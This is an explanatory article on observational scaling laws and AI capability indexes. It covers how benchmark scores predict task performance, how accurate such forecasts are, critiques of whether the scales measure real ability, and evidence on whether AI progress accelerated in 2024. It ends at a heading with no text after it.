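The curve fits poorly across models with different training recipes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) included these five models in the set they collected for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Model | Training compute (10^21 FLOPs) | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
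| Phi-2 | 23 | 58% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84 | 44% | 13% |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 93 | 32% | 34% |
| Yi 6B | 108 | 64% | 16% |
| BLOOM 176B | 387 | 31% | 12% |

BLOOM used 17 times as much compute as Phi-2 but scores only slightly above random guessing on MMLU. Part of the gap arises because Phi-2 learned from synthetic text, and its compute figure leaves out the compute used to generate that text. StarCoder, which was trained on code, beats Llama 2 7B by 21 points on programming but trails it by 12 on general knowledge, so no single function of compute can produce both results.

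Fitting a separate curve to each family avoids this problem, but most families come in only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues found that an accurate forecast typically needs at least five models from a family. Even then, the forecast for each of the Qwen1.5 and OPT families was good on one task and poor on another.

A developer could train more sizes, but 130 training runs is beyond most research groups. Small runs are a risky substitute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those built from small models are unreliable. Borrowing part of the formula from another family sometimes works. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% this way. But for the largest OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, the error was 37% when they extrapolated from an 8.7-billion-parameter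 model, and still 15% from a 30-billion-parameter one.

### Putting abilities between compute and scores

Ruan and colleagues assume that compute affects scores only through a short list of abilities, *S*, which has three numbers for each model. Three equations describe how the parts connect:

1. score on standard benchmark *i* ≈ *γᵢ* · *S*
2. *S* ≈ *θ_f* × log *C* + *ν_f*
3. score on the target task ≈ σ(*β* · *S* + *α*)

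The dot means multiplying each of the three abilities by its own weight and adding the results. In the second equation, *f* stands for the model family. Each family has its own rate of turning compute into abilities (*θ_f*) and its own starting level (*ν_f*).

The first and third equations have no *f* because the central assumption is that two models with the same abilities should get the same scores, regardless of their family or how much compute they needed. If this holds, researchers can fit a single curve to all families at once, using dozens of points instead of three to five.

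Within one family, the second and third equations combine into Owen's formula, with *w* equal to *β* · *θ_f*, so the compute scaling law is a special case of the observational one. The first and third equations also work without the second, so the method can include models such as GPT-4 whose training compute is secret.

### Eight benchmarks and three components

The data cover 77 base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. The models come from 21 families, and those whose compute is known span a nearly 50,000-fold range. The eight standard benchmarks are MMLU for knowledge, ARC-C, HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, GSM8K for maths, HumanEval for programming, TruthfulQA for truthfulness and XWinograd for multilingual ability.

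The abilities are the first three principal components of this table of scores. Together they capture about 97% of the variation between models.

- **First component:** a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which captures nearly 80% by itself. Ruan and colleagues call it general capability.
- **Second component:** emphasises maths and programming, and they call it reasoning.
- **Third component:** mostly reflects programming.

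The 97% figure depends on the sample, in which models range from 70 million to 180 billion parameters. If the first component mostly tracks model size, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues, it would explain less of the variance among models of similar size.

Ruan and colleagues checked the second equation by plotting the first component against log compute within each family. Straight lines fitted with an R² above 0.9, even for StarCoder and the multilingual BLOOM. The second and third components also tended to follow straight lines, but less closely. Many of these lines run through only three to five points, so the high R² is weaker evidence than it looks.

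### The procedure

1. Collect the scores of many models on the standard benchmarks. Fill any gaps by estimating the missing scores from the first component. In these data, under 1% of the scores were missing.
2. Subtract each benchmark's average and extract three principal components. Each model now has three ability scores.
3. Run the same models on the target task and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1.
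4. Find the *β* and *α* that make σ(*β* · *S* + *α*) match the results most closely. The fit can also add a floor of up to 20% for tasks where even a weak model gets some answers right, but in most cases the best floor was zero.
5. For a new model, run only the standard benchmarks, compute its three abilities with the weights from step 2, and put them into the formula from step 4.

Step 3 uses the most resources, but it doesn't need all 77 models. Ruan and colleagues searched for small groups of model families whose abilities are spread out enough to determine the curve well. This search uses only the abilities, so they could do it before running any target task. Their 12-model set consists of three Llama 2 models, two Llama 3 models, three versions of the programming model DeepSeek-Coder and four Falcon models.

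### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, with only three benchmarks and two abilities to keep the arithmetic short. Models X and Y have scores on all three benchmarks but not on the target task.

| | Knowledge | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the fitted models | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Model X | 62% | 48% | 38% |
| Model Y | 80% | 48% | 20% |
| Weight in ability 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
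| Weight in ability 2 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

X is 0.12, 0.18 and 0.18 above the averages. Its first ability is 0.67 × 0.12 + 0.67 × 0.18 + 0.33 × 0.18 = 0.26, and its second is −0.67 × 0.12 + 0.33 × 0.18 + 0.67 × 0.18 = 0.10. For Y, the same calculation gives abilities of 0.32 and −0.14.

Suppose the target is a task in which the model has to repair software, and that the fit to other models gave

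score = σ(5 × ability 1 + 7 × ability 2 − 1)

For X, the sum in brackets is 1.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 1, so the predicted score is 73%. For Y, it is 1.6 − 0.98 − 1 = −0.38, so the predicted score is 41%. Both models average 49% on the three benchmarks, and Y is slightly ahead on the first ability. The predictions differ because X's strengths are in maths and coding, which a single average would not show.

### Compute as the unit

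The sum in brackets, which Ruan and colleagues call *P*, is a scale in log-odds for one particular task. They convert it into compute by asking how many FLOPs a model from a reference family would need to match the model in question. They chose Llama 2 as the reference because it was widely used. First they fit a straight line, *P* = *w* × log *C* + *b*, to the Llama 2 models alone. Then they solve it for the compute:

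log (equivalent compute) = (*P* − *b*) / *w*

One of the fitted laws is for GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. With compute in units of 10^21 FLOPs and logarithms to base 10, the law is *P* = 2.04 × log *C* − 5.53. A model equivalent to Llama 2 7B, which has 84 units of compute, should score about 17%, and one with ten times as much compute should score 61%.

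Applying two of the published laws to the five models from the earlier table gives these figures, all in 10^21 FLOPs.

| Model | Actual compute | Equivalent for GSM8K with chain of thought | Equivalent for two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 23 | 1,300 | 270 |
| Llama 2 7B | 84 | 80 | 76 |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 93 | 61 | 51 |
| Yi 6B | 108 | 340 | 110 |
| BLOOM 176B | 387 | 37 | 49 |

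Llama 2 7B's equivalent compute is close to its actual compute, as it should be. BLOOM's is about a tenth of its actual compute. Yi 6B's is three times its actual compute on the word problems but about equal to it on multiplication. A model's equivalent compute therefore depends on the target task as well as the reference family.

Some equivalents also refer to Llama 2 models that don't exist. Phi-2's 1,300 units are more than the 840 used to train Llama 2 70B, the largest in the family, so the figure is extrapolated from a line based on three models. The extrapolation goes much further on AgentBench, a set of tasks in which models act over several steps. There the fitted curve reaches its midpoint at about 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, around 400 times the compute used for Llama 2 70B.

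Ruan and colleagues suggest using the first component as a measure that doesn't depend on a target task, which makes it a common scale. It separates models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute, whereas HellaSwag scores saturate for large models and small models score little better than chance on MMLU.

### Which skills a task draws on

Since the abilities are weighted sums of benchmark scores, the fitted formula can be rewritten as weights on the benchmarks. In the invented example, the weight on coding is 5 × 0.33 + 7 × 0.67, or about 6.3, and the weights on maths and knowledge are 5.7 and −1.3. The repair task seems to draw on coding and maths, and knowledge adds nothing once those are accounted for.

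For AgentBench, the largest weights are on HumanEval (2.63) and MMLU (2.34), and all others are below 1. For AgentBoard, another agent benchmark, the largest are on HumanEval (3.36) and GSM8K (2.28). Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability matters a great deal for agents, which is plausible because agents often work by writing code or commands.

Other weights are hard to interpret as skills. In the law for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight by far is 34 on XWinograd, the multilingual test, and WinoGrande has a weight of −8. Knowing more languages doesn't make anyone better at subtraction, but Ruan and colleagues had left GSM8K out of the inputs for arithmetic tasks, so the fit had no direct measure of maths. When benchmark scores rise and fall together, weight can also shift between them with little effect on the predictions. The weights are a reasonable source of hypotheses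 about what a task requires, but testing one would mean improving a single skill and checking whether the task score also improves.

### What the curves are for

Researchers can use these laws to judge whether a technique will stay useful as models improve. Ruan and colleagues fit one law to GSM8K scores with chain-of-thought prompting and another to scores without it. Without the prompting, the formula gives a score of 6% for a model equivalent to Llama 2 7B and 17% for one with ten times the compute. With it, the scores are 17% and 61%. The gain grows from about 10 points to 44, so a researcher who tried the technique only on small models would underrate it.

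Observational scaling laws can also help study abilities that seem to appear suddenly. On the fitted curve for three-digit subtraction, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes only about six times as much compute. Two neighbouring model sizes in one family can differ in compute by nearly that much, so the smaller may fail almost every problem and the larger solve almost all of them. Plotting many families on one axis adds models in between, and the jump then looks like a steep but smooth curve.

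The method requires scores from a finished model, so developers can't use it to plan training, for example to choose between a larger model and more training data. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't account for contamination. If answers to a standard benchmark leaked into a model's training data, they would raise its estimated abilities and therefore every prediction based on them.

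### How this differs from a capability index

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | Observational scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities per model | one | three |
| Link from ability to the input benchmarks | an S-curve for each benchmark | a weighted sum |
| Missing scores | copes with many | needs a nearly complete table |
| Training compute | not used | used to convert results into FLOPs |
| Main output | a score that ranks models | a predicted score on one chosen task |

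The index treats all its benchmarks alike, so each one helps determine the scale. An observational law estimates abilities without the target task and uses that task only to fit the final curve. This makes the law better suited to predicting a specific result. It is less suited to a public ranking because its abilities have no agreed zero or unit and the equivalent compute changes with the task.

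Like a plain average, its weighted sums take no account of saturation, because only the target score goes through a logistic curve.

In an observational scaling law, the conversion into equivalent FLOPs relies on abilities rising linearly with log compute within the reference family. Epoch AI's index requires no assumption about compute.

Two later methods combine features of Ruan and colleagues' law and Owen's. In *Sloth*, one of the two, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) point out that the first law needs a finished model, while Owen's can forecast an untrained model but ignores its family. In their law, extra parameters and training text raise skill at the same rates in every family, and families differ only in a fixed efficiency term. Testing one model is enough to estimate that term, and the law can then forecast a larger model in the family before anyone trains it.

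*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shared rates but estimates the abilities as item response theory does, with a logistic curve and a guessing rate for each benchmark. It also ties each ability to benchmarks that are assumed to measure only that ability, so "mathematical reasoning" is defined before the model is fitted. Both methods assume that all families gain ability at the same rates. Ho and colleagues estimated different rates for LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, which suggests that this assumption may hold only roughly.

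## How accurate are the predictions of observational scaling laws?

An observational scaling law is useful only if a curve fitted to weaker models still holds for stronger ones. Ruan and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 77 base models, the largest being Falcon 180B, and on 27 chat models up to GPT-4 and Claude 2. The results show how well the method worked on models of that time, which are now outdated.

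### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

The researchers fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the 30 trained with more. They used only those 47 models to extract the principal components and fill in missing scores, so no information about the test models could leak into the fit. As baselines, they fitted the same kind of curve to training compute and to the number of parameters.

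Compute is only a rough guide to how strong a model is. For example, BLOOM 176B was one of the 30 models whose scores had to be predicted, while the much stronger Phi-2 was one of the models used to fit the curve.

Ruan and colleagues first predicted scores on four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier research had called "emergent" because small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. The tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. The usual compute cutoff for the fitted models made the test too easy on the two arithmetic tasks, since many of those models already had near-perfect scores. The researchers therefore lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the inputs.

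The law accurately predicted the rise in scores on all four tasks, even though most of the models it was fitted to did poorly. Predictions from training compute had much larger errors on both the fitted and the held-out models, and predictions from the number of parameters were worse still. On another task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, the law's forecast missed the real trend, possibly because none of the input benchmarks measures that skill. The margins of error were wide on the Persian questions, where few of the fitted models scored above chance.

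These results don't depend much on the cutoff between the models used to fit the law and those held out. When Ruan and colleagues varied the share of models held out from 60% down to 5%, the three-component law had a much lower total error than the baselines in 7 of 8 set-ups on the emergent tasks. But they chose three components partly because that number predicted best in most experiments, so they used the held-out results both to choose the method and to test it.

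Compute alone predicted average scores reasonably well on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks. Averaging over many tasks probably smooths out the differences between individual ones. The observational law had a smaller advantage on these averages, and part of it came from the Phi models, which score much higher than their compute suggests.

### Agents and prompting techniques

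For agents, Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The law predicted their scores accurately even though the models used to fit it scored more than 10% lower. Compute scaling laws couldn't make these predictions because the developers don't publish the models' training compute.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers one or two models per benchmark. A harder test on AgentBench held out the top fifth of models, and the forecasts followed the overall trend but were somewhat too low.

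The third set of tests checked whether weak models' scores can be used to predict how much a prompting technique will help strong models. The techniques were chain-of-thought prompting with eight worked examples, and self-consistency, in which the model writes out five solutions and gives the most common answer. The law again predicted the stronger models' GSM8K scores, with and without these techniques, more accurately than compute did.

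The published formulas imply that self-consistency adds little to chain of thought. It adds about 1 point to the score of a model equivalent to Llama 2 7B and 5 points for a model with ten times the compute. For a model with a hundred times the compute it adds only 2 points, because chain of thought alone already reaches 92%. The result for the largest model is an extrapolation, but the pattern makes sense, because voting among five answers can't help much when nearly all are wrong or nearly all are right.

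### Replacing 47 models with 12

Ruan and colleagues picked their small sets of models by V-optimality, a criterion from the theory of experimental design that estimates how large a regression's prediction errors will be from the choice of data points alone. With a single ability, measured from the average model, the criterion reduces to

expected error ∝ (sum of squared abilities of all models) / (sum of squared abilities of the chosen models)

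The sum of squared abilities in the denominator is 8 for two models with abilities of −2 and 2, but only 0.5 for models at −0.5 and 0.5, so the first pair gives an expected error 16 times smaller. Models far from the average determine the slope of a line much better than models close to it. With three abilities per model, the chosen models need to be spread out in all three directions.

The researchers tried every combination of the 21 families. Twelve models chosen this way predicted the GSM8K results nearly as well as all 47 did, and errors had mostly levelled off by about eight models. Randomly selected models gave much worse predictions, even with 16 of them. The researchers tested this on one benchmark under three prompting methods, and a set that works for maths may be a poor choice for a task that depends on another skill.

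### The predictions registered in May 2024

Researchers can adjust a method until it passes hold-out tests on existing models. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on new models four months later. By 1 September they had collected 20 new base models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2 72B and versions of Gemma 2 and DeepSeek V2. Llama 3.1 405B used about six times as much training compute as the largest run in the original data.

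The formulas extrapolated accurately to the new models on the emergent tasks and gave reasonable forecasts on GSM8K. The predictions for GSM8K without chain of thought were somewhat inaccurate, but still better than predictions based on compute.

This test is the strongest evidence in the paper, because nobody could have tuned the formulas to models that didn't exist yet. It confirms the link between abilities and target scores, but it doesn't show that the method can forecast how good the next generation will be, because the method needs a finished model's benchmark scores.

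They also fitted new laws to three harder benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, and again beat the compute-based predictions. They left out MMLU-Pro because it was too easy to predict from the inputs, and IFEval and MuSR because existing open models barely scored above a trivial level. Leaving out IFEval and MuSR favours the method, because benchmarks like these give it little to learn from.

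### Forecasts with a margin of error

Sloth, a scaling law by Maia Polo and colleagues, can predict a larger model's performance before the model is trained. Cai and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Sloth, object that its predictions are single numbers with no margin of error, and that its estimates are not guaranteed to converge to the right values as data accumulate. Their own framework is meant to provide both a margin of error and that guarantee.

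They fitted it to 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks, drawn from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only 98 models appear in both versions, so many scores are missing. They chose four skills, because the fit improved sharply up to three and levelled off after four. A model's level on each skill is

skill = family efficiency + *a* × ln(parameters) + *b* × ln(training tokens) + an interaction term

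| Skill | Benchmark that defines it | *a* (parameters) | *b* (training tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language | BIG-Bench Hard | 0.66 | 0.45 |

One unit of skill is the standard deviation of efficiency between model families. Ignoring the interaction term, which is small for mathematics, doubling the training text adds about 0.5 units of mathematical skill (0.77 × ln 2), while doubling the parameters adds 0.3. For common sense, doubling the parameters adds more than doubling the training text.

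Cai and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true values as the number of families grows, and that their errors follow a bell curve. The proofs assume that the equation has the right form, including that all families share the same rates, so they account for uncertainty from limited data but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

The researchers tested the 95% intervals on held-out models such as Qwen2 72B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 1.5 34B. Smaller models from the same families stayed in the fit, so this tests predictions for larger versions of known models. Nearly all of the intervals contained the real score. The intervals were narrow on most benchmarks but wide on GPQA and MuSR, where scores don't rise cleanly with the number of parameters. Most of the width comes from the scatter of real scores around the curve, so fitting more models of the same kind wouldn't narrow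 the intervals much.

### Does the main ability only measure size?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Ryan Kearns posted in 2026, argues that factor models and principal components are both flawed because they are fitted to a table of scores without information about each model's size. Larger models do better on nearly every task, so scores on the dimension that best summarises the table rise with model size. Psychologists could ignore this problem because people have no equivalent of a parameter count.

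A second weakness of principal component analysis is that, unlike a factor model, it has no separate term for each benchmark, so it counts the effects of an odd answer format or a confusing prompt as ability.

Kearns tested these claims on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and the log of model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. The first principal component captured about three-quarters of the variance in scores, and the log of model size explained 53% of the variation in it.

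These figures support a weaker claim than the one in the thesis. Size is clearly a large part of the main factor, but about half of the factor's variation is unrelated to size. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from size.

The proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, tells the fit how large each model is. It has two steps:

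1. capability = *w* × ln(parameters) + a remainder specific to the model
2. converted score = weighted sum of capabilities + an error specific to the task

The converted score is the log of the model size that would normally earn the original score, according to a logistic curve for that task. The conversion makes the fit S-shaped and corrects for guessing.

With five capabilities, three factors replaced the dominant one and accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. As models get larger, the first rises earliest, and it is strongest on tasks such as counting objects. The second involves sarcasm and everyday causal judgement. The third appears mostly in the largest models and involves keeping track of changes over several steps.

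The S-curve seems to have produced this cleaner picture by breaking up the dominant factor, although Kearns credits the separation of size from ability. An ordinary factor model fitted to the converted scores, with no information about size, also produced three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also still explains between 38% and 55% of the variation in the three new capabilities.

The measures of fit are also mixed. The ordinary factor model on converted scores reproduced the correlations between subtasks slightly better, with a comparative fit index of 0.984 against 0.978 for the structured model, where 1 is perfect. The structured model did better on the Akaike information criterion, which combines goodness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters (218,743 against 222,038, where lower is better). Some of that advantage is expected, because the structured model also receives the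 size of each AI model.

The prediction test is more relevant to scaling laws. Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the hidden subtask using the bottom 80% of its scores and predicted the top 20%. The errors are in squared units of log size, so their square roots show by what factor a method typically misjudges the size corresponding to a score.

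| Method | Average squared error | Typical misjudgement of size |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 2.9-fold |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 | 3.4-fold |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 6.6-fold |

The structured model beat the observational law on 12 of the 19 subtasks. If each method were equally likely to win each subtask, the structured model would win at least 12 about 18% of the time. The difference in average error was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask on ordering events in time. Both methods predicted much better than model size alone. This agrees with the original paper's comparisons and covers far more models, though many of them are closely related.

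### What breaks the predictions

New training recipes are the hardest test of the law's central assumption, that models with equal abilities get equal scores. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues found that the Phi models and DeepSeek-Coder began to benefit from chain of thought at lower compute than other model families, but that their gains then grew more slowly.

Reasoning models are a bigger change, and the first arrived in September 2024, when the registered predictions were last checked. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which supplied data for both later studies, closed in March 2025. According to Kearns, the leaderboard's creators explained that models were improving at reasoning and agentic work, which its six benchmarks didn't assess. These tests therefore don't establish how accurate the laws are for current reasoning models or for agents on long tasks. Related methods give mixed evidence. Zhou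 and colleagues' predictions were weakest for reasoning models, but Krumdick and colleagues' predictions held up on the one reasoning model they checked.

Forecasts also depend on how much compute a model uses while answering. Ruan and colleagues needed a separate formula for each way of prompting the same models on GSM8K. Many current models can run at several levels of effort, and each level behaves like a different model, so a forecast would need the standard benchmarks and the target task to be run at the same level. The researchers list heavier use of compute at answer time as an extension they hadn't tested.

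Contaminated benchmarks distort predictions most when a law gives them a large weight. In the law for AgentBoard, if leaked answers raise a model's HumanEval score by 10 points, the predicted log-odds rise by 0.34, which raises the forecast by about 8 points near the middle of the curve. Some laws are far more sensitive. In the law for three-digit subtraction, 3 extra points on the multilingual test XWinograd raise a forecast from 50% to 74%, so even ordinary measurement noise can make a prediction unreliable.

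Saturated input benchmarks limit how high a score a law can predict. GPT-4 already scored 96% on ARC-C and 95% on HellaSwag in the original data. For a model with full marks on all seven inputs, the published formulas predict 62% on AgentBench and 59% on AgentBoard. Any later model with full marks would get the same forecast, however much better it was as an agent. Harder input benchmarks would raise this limit, but researchers would have to run the older models on them and refit the law. Weak models that all score near zero on the harder benchmarks would add little information.

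Predictions beyond the range of the data are the least reliable. Cai and colleagues therefore limit their calculations to 180 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, but they apply each limit separately. With 4 × 10^21 FLOPs of compute, their formula predicts that training a model of 70 million parameters on 9.5 trillion tokens would produce the most mathematical skill. Both numbers are within the limits, but the data probably include no model close to that combination. The result is better treated as evidence that maths benefits from more training text than as a plan for a model.

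## Is an equal step on these scales an equal gain in ability?

An observational scaling law only has to predict scores, so equal steps on its ability scale don't have to be equal gains in ability. But claims about the speed of AI progress, such as "progress doubled this year", make sense only if a point gained this year is as large a gain in ability as a point gained last year.

Epoch AI describes its capability index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch also treats a change in the slope of the index's trend as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. But other quantities, such as METR's time horizon, need not rise in proportion to the index.

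Lewis argues that no current measure of AI, including the ECI, justifies treating equal steps as equal gains in ability. On this view, the order of the models is mostly trustworthy, but the distances between them come from the assumptions used to fit the scale.

In an early result on the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was possibly double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people found the later advance less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the strong models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis offers the simpler explanation that nothing in the method ties distances on the scale to how impressive a model is. The current index starts in 2023 and leaves out GPT-3, so it no longer includes this comparison.

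### From a score to an ability

Treating a score as an amount of ability requires two inferences, first from the score to whatever the test measures, and then from that to the ability people care about.

In sprinting, we can safely treat a ratio of scores as a ratio of ability. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. The same inference fails for memory tests, even though the number of digits a person can repeat back is a good count. A memory athlete who has trained from seven digits to several hundred can recall dozens of times as many, but isn't dozens of times as intelligent.

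Ranking two models requires little from either inference. If higher scores tend to go with more ability, the model with the higher score is probably better. Comparing the sizes of two gaps between models requires both relationships to be almost exact.

### The curve decides the distances

The ECI uses the logistic curve to turn scores into distances. If one model scores 27% on a benchmark of slope 1 and another scores 88%, the curve places them 3 units apart. IQ tests use the bell curve for the same purpose. The builders of each scale choose its curve, and that choice determines which steps count as equal.

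Data can sometimes help in choosing a curve. Chess ratings once assumed that players' performances follow a bell curve, but weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the bell curve predicted, and the logistic curve fit those results better. AI benchmark data help less, because scores near 0% and 100% are noisy and most plausible curves look alike in the middle. That is why Ho and colleagues' straight line did as well as the S-curve.

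Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly small problem by itself. A different curve would change the gap between two neighbouring models but would barely affect the overall pattern. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives a very similar chart, and the ranks and the ECI scores correlate at about 0.97.

### What is left without a shared curve

A more serious problem is the assumption that the curves relating ability to score differ between benchmarks only in position and steepness. This implies that, on any given test in the index, going from 27% to 50% takes the same gain in ability as going from 88% to 95%.

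In this invented example, three models take two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1.

| | Model J | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on benchmark 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Score on benchmark 2 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Ability, if both curves are logistic | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability, if the curves may have any rising shape | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The last row fits the scores exactly as well as the row above it if we redraw the curve for benchmark 1 to pass through 50% at 0, 73% at 1 and 88% at 3, and redraw the other curve to match. The redrawn curves are no longer logistic, since a logistic curve through the first two of those points would reach 95% at 3. But if the curves don't have to be logistic, the gap from K to L could be equal to the gap from J to K, twice as large or a hundred times as large.

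Mokken scaling is a version of item response theory that assumes only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises, without fixing the shape of the curve. It can use items that stricter versions would reject, but it produces only a ranking.

Ranking models by ability doesn't measure how fast ability improves. Suppose every other company stops releasing models and Anthropic has one much better model ready. Releasing it directly would raise the record by one rank, but releasing a hundred small upgrades first would raise the record by more than a hundred ranks in the same period.

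Benchmarks may not all share one curve shape, because a benchmark's curve depends on how its designers spread the difficulty of the questions. As ability increases, scores on a test made half of easy questions and half of very hard ones would rise, level off around 50%, and rise again, which a single logistic curve cannot do at any slope.

### Equal steps in answering questions

The Rasch model, at the opposite extreme, gives all items the same slope. One unit of ability then adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on every item, and in that sense the steps are equal. Builders of an AI index could try to assemble benchmarks with nearly identical slopes and fit this model to them. But Lewis notes that tests chosen because they fit the model can't be used as evidence that the model is true.

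Even a successful Rasch scale would have equal steps only in the log-odds of a correct answer. If you get 6 out of 10 on a maths test and a friend gets 4, your odds of a right answer are 3 to 2 and your friend's are 2 to 3. Your odds are 2.25 times as high, but that doesn't mean you are 2.25 times as good at maths.

Odds also depend on how sharply a test separates the people who take it. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always prefer her, but one who notices only differences of 50% will choose nearly at random. A rating based on who gets the job would put Alice far ahead of Bob in the first case and close to him in the second, though neither person's productivity changed.

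Such a scale suits games best, because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. But even in chess, where the strongest programs would not lose to a human in thousands of games, few people would call them thousands of times better. Much of their record comes from never making the clear mistakes that humans eventually make.

Most AI indexes, including the ECI, use different slopes for different tests, which puts them between the Mokken and Rasch models. Lewis thinks they have the drawbacks of both, because one unit of ability no longer changes the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every item, and the distances between scores still depend on an assumed curve.

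### Older versions of the dispute

Psychologists debated this question long before AI benchmarks existed. Joel Michell objected that psychological testing as a whole assumes mental traits are quantities without showing that they are. Researchers who use these methods build equal steps into the model and then report them as if they were findings.

One of Michell's puzzles concerns perfect items, which every model below a certain ability always fails and every model above it always passes. A model that passes ten such items is better than one that passes nine, but the results don't show how far apart the ten thresholds are. So the distances can no longer be measured once the items are perfectly sharp, which seems odd if ability is a real quantity, because better measurement shouldn't make it harder to detect.

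The usual reply is that sharper items aren't better measurements, since a yes-or-no answer gives less information than a chance of success. This holds only if the uncertainty in the answers comes from ability rather than noise. The argument is weaker still for an index built on whole benchmarks, because much of the gradual rise in a benchmark's curve comes from its mix of easy and hard questions.

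School testing offers the closest human parallel to the ECI. To follow pupils' progress over many years, test makers put the tests for different grades on one scale, a process called vertical scaling. Young pupils can't take the tests for the oldest, so test makers have to link the two through the grades in between. Depending on the method, children's progress seems to slow down or speed up as they go through school, and there is little evidence to show which is right.

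The AI version has much less data. An item bank for a human ability test may contain hundreds of items, each answered by thousands of people. The ECI has a few dozen benchmarks with a single overall score per model, and most of its few hundred models were tested on only a minority of them.

### Tests that change with the models

Test makers also worry about drift, a change in an item's difficulty or slope over time. In AI evaluation, the whole collection of tests drifts, because researchers design new benchmarks to separate current models and stop running old ones that no longer separate them.

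Suppose the best models gain 2 units of log-odds a year on older benchmarks and 3 a year on newer ones. Ability may be growing 1.5 times as fast as before, or it may be growing at the old pace while the newer benchmarks have slopes 1.5 times as steep. To tell these apart, the fit compares models tested on both sets of benchmarks. But by the time a model does well enough on a new benchmark to be informative, it is often near full marks on the old one, and its estimated position there depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

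### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best real-world test of these worries is an acceleration that several measures show in 2024. Ho and colleagues looked for one by fitting two connected straight lines to the capability of record-setting models and estimating from the data where the lines meet. They found a break in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just under the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

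They also tested the procedure on simulated data. At moderate noise, it detected a doubling of capability growth within two to three months. But when growth had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered). The break on its own is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, and they recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations for further checks. The simulated benchmarks also grew harder at a steady pace, so these trials provide little evidence about how the procedure performs when the character of the tests changes.

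Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger study. It tested eight kinds of trend on four measures. The trends range from a single straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. The study fitted each trend to the earlier data and scored it on how well it predicted the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which spreads each gain over the days between releases, so that frequent small releases don't look like faster progress.

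On three of the four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best description was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models made an immediate jump on these measures and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, an index based on the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

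Epoch AI repeated the comparison for the ECI with data from September 2026. On the published trend lines, reasoning models were about 4.7 points ahead in September 2024, when the first of them came out. That lead equals roughly nine months of progress at the older pace. The table compares the growth rates, including the METR figures that Ho and colleagues cite for comparison.

| Measure | Before | After | Ratio |
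|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scale of Ho and colleagues | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| ECI | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | about 2.2 |
| METR time horizon | doubled every 7 months | doubled every 4 months | 1.75 |

The first two rows use the same method on overlapping data, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence. The break in the first row came about five months before the first reasoning models, which weakens the case that reasoning models caused the change. For the ECI, the researchers chose the split themselves, counting every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

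### A rival explanation

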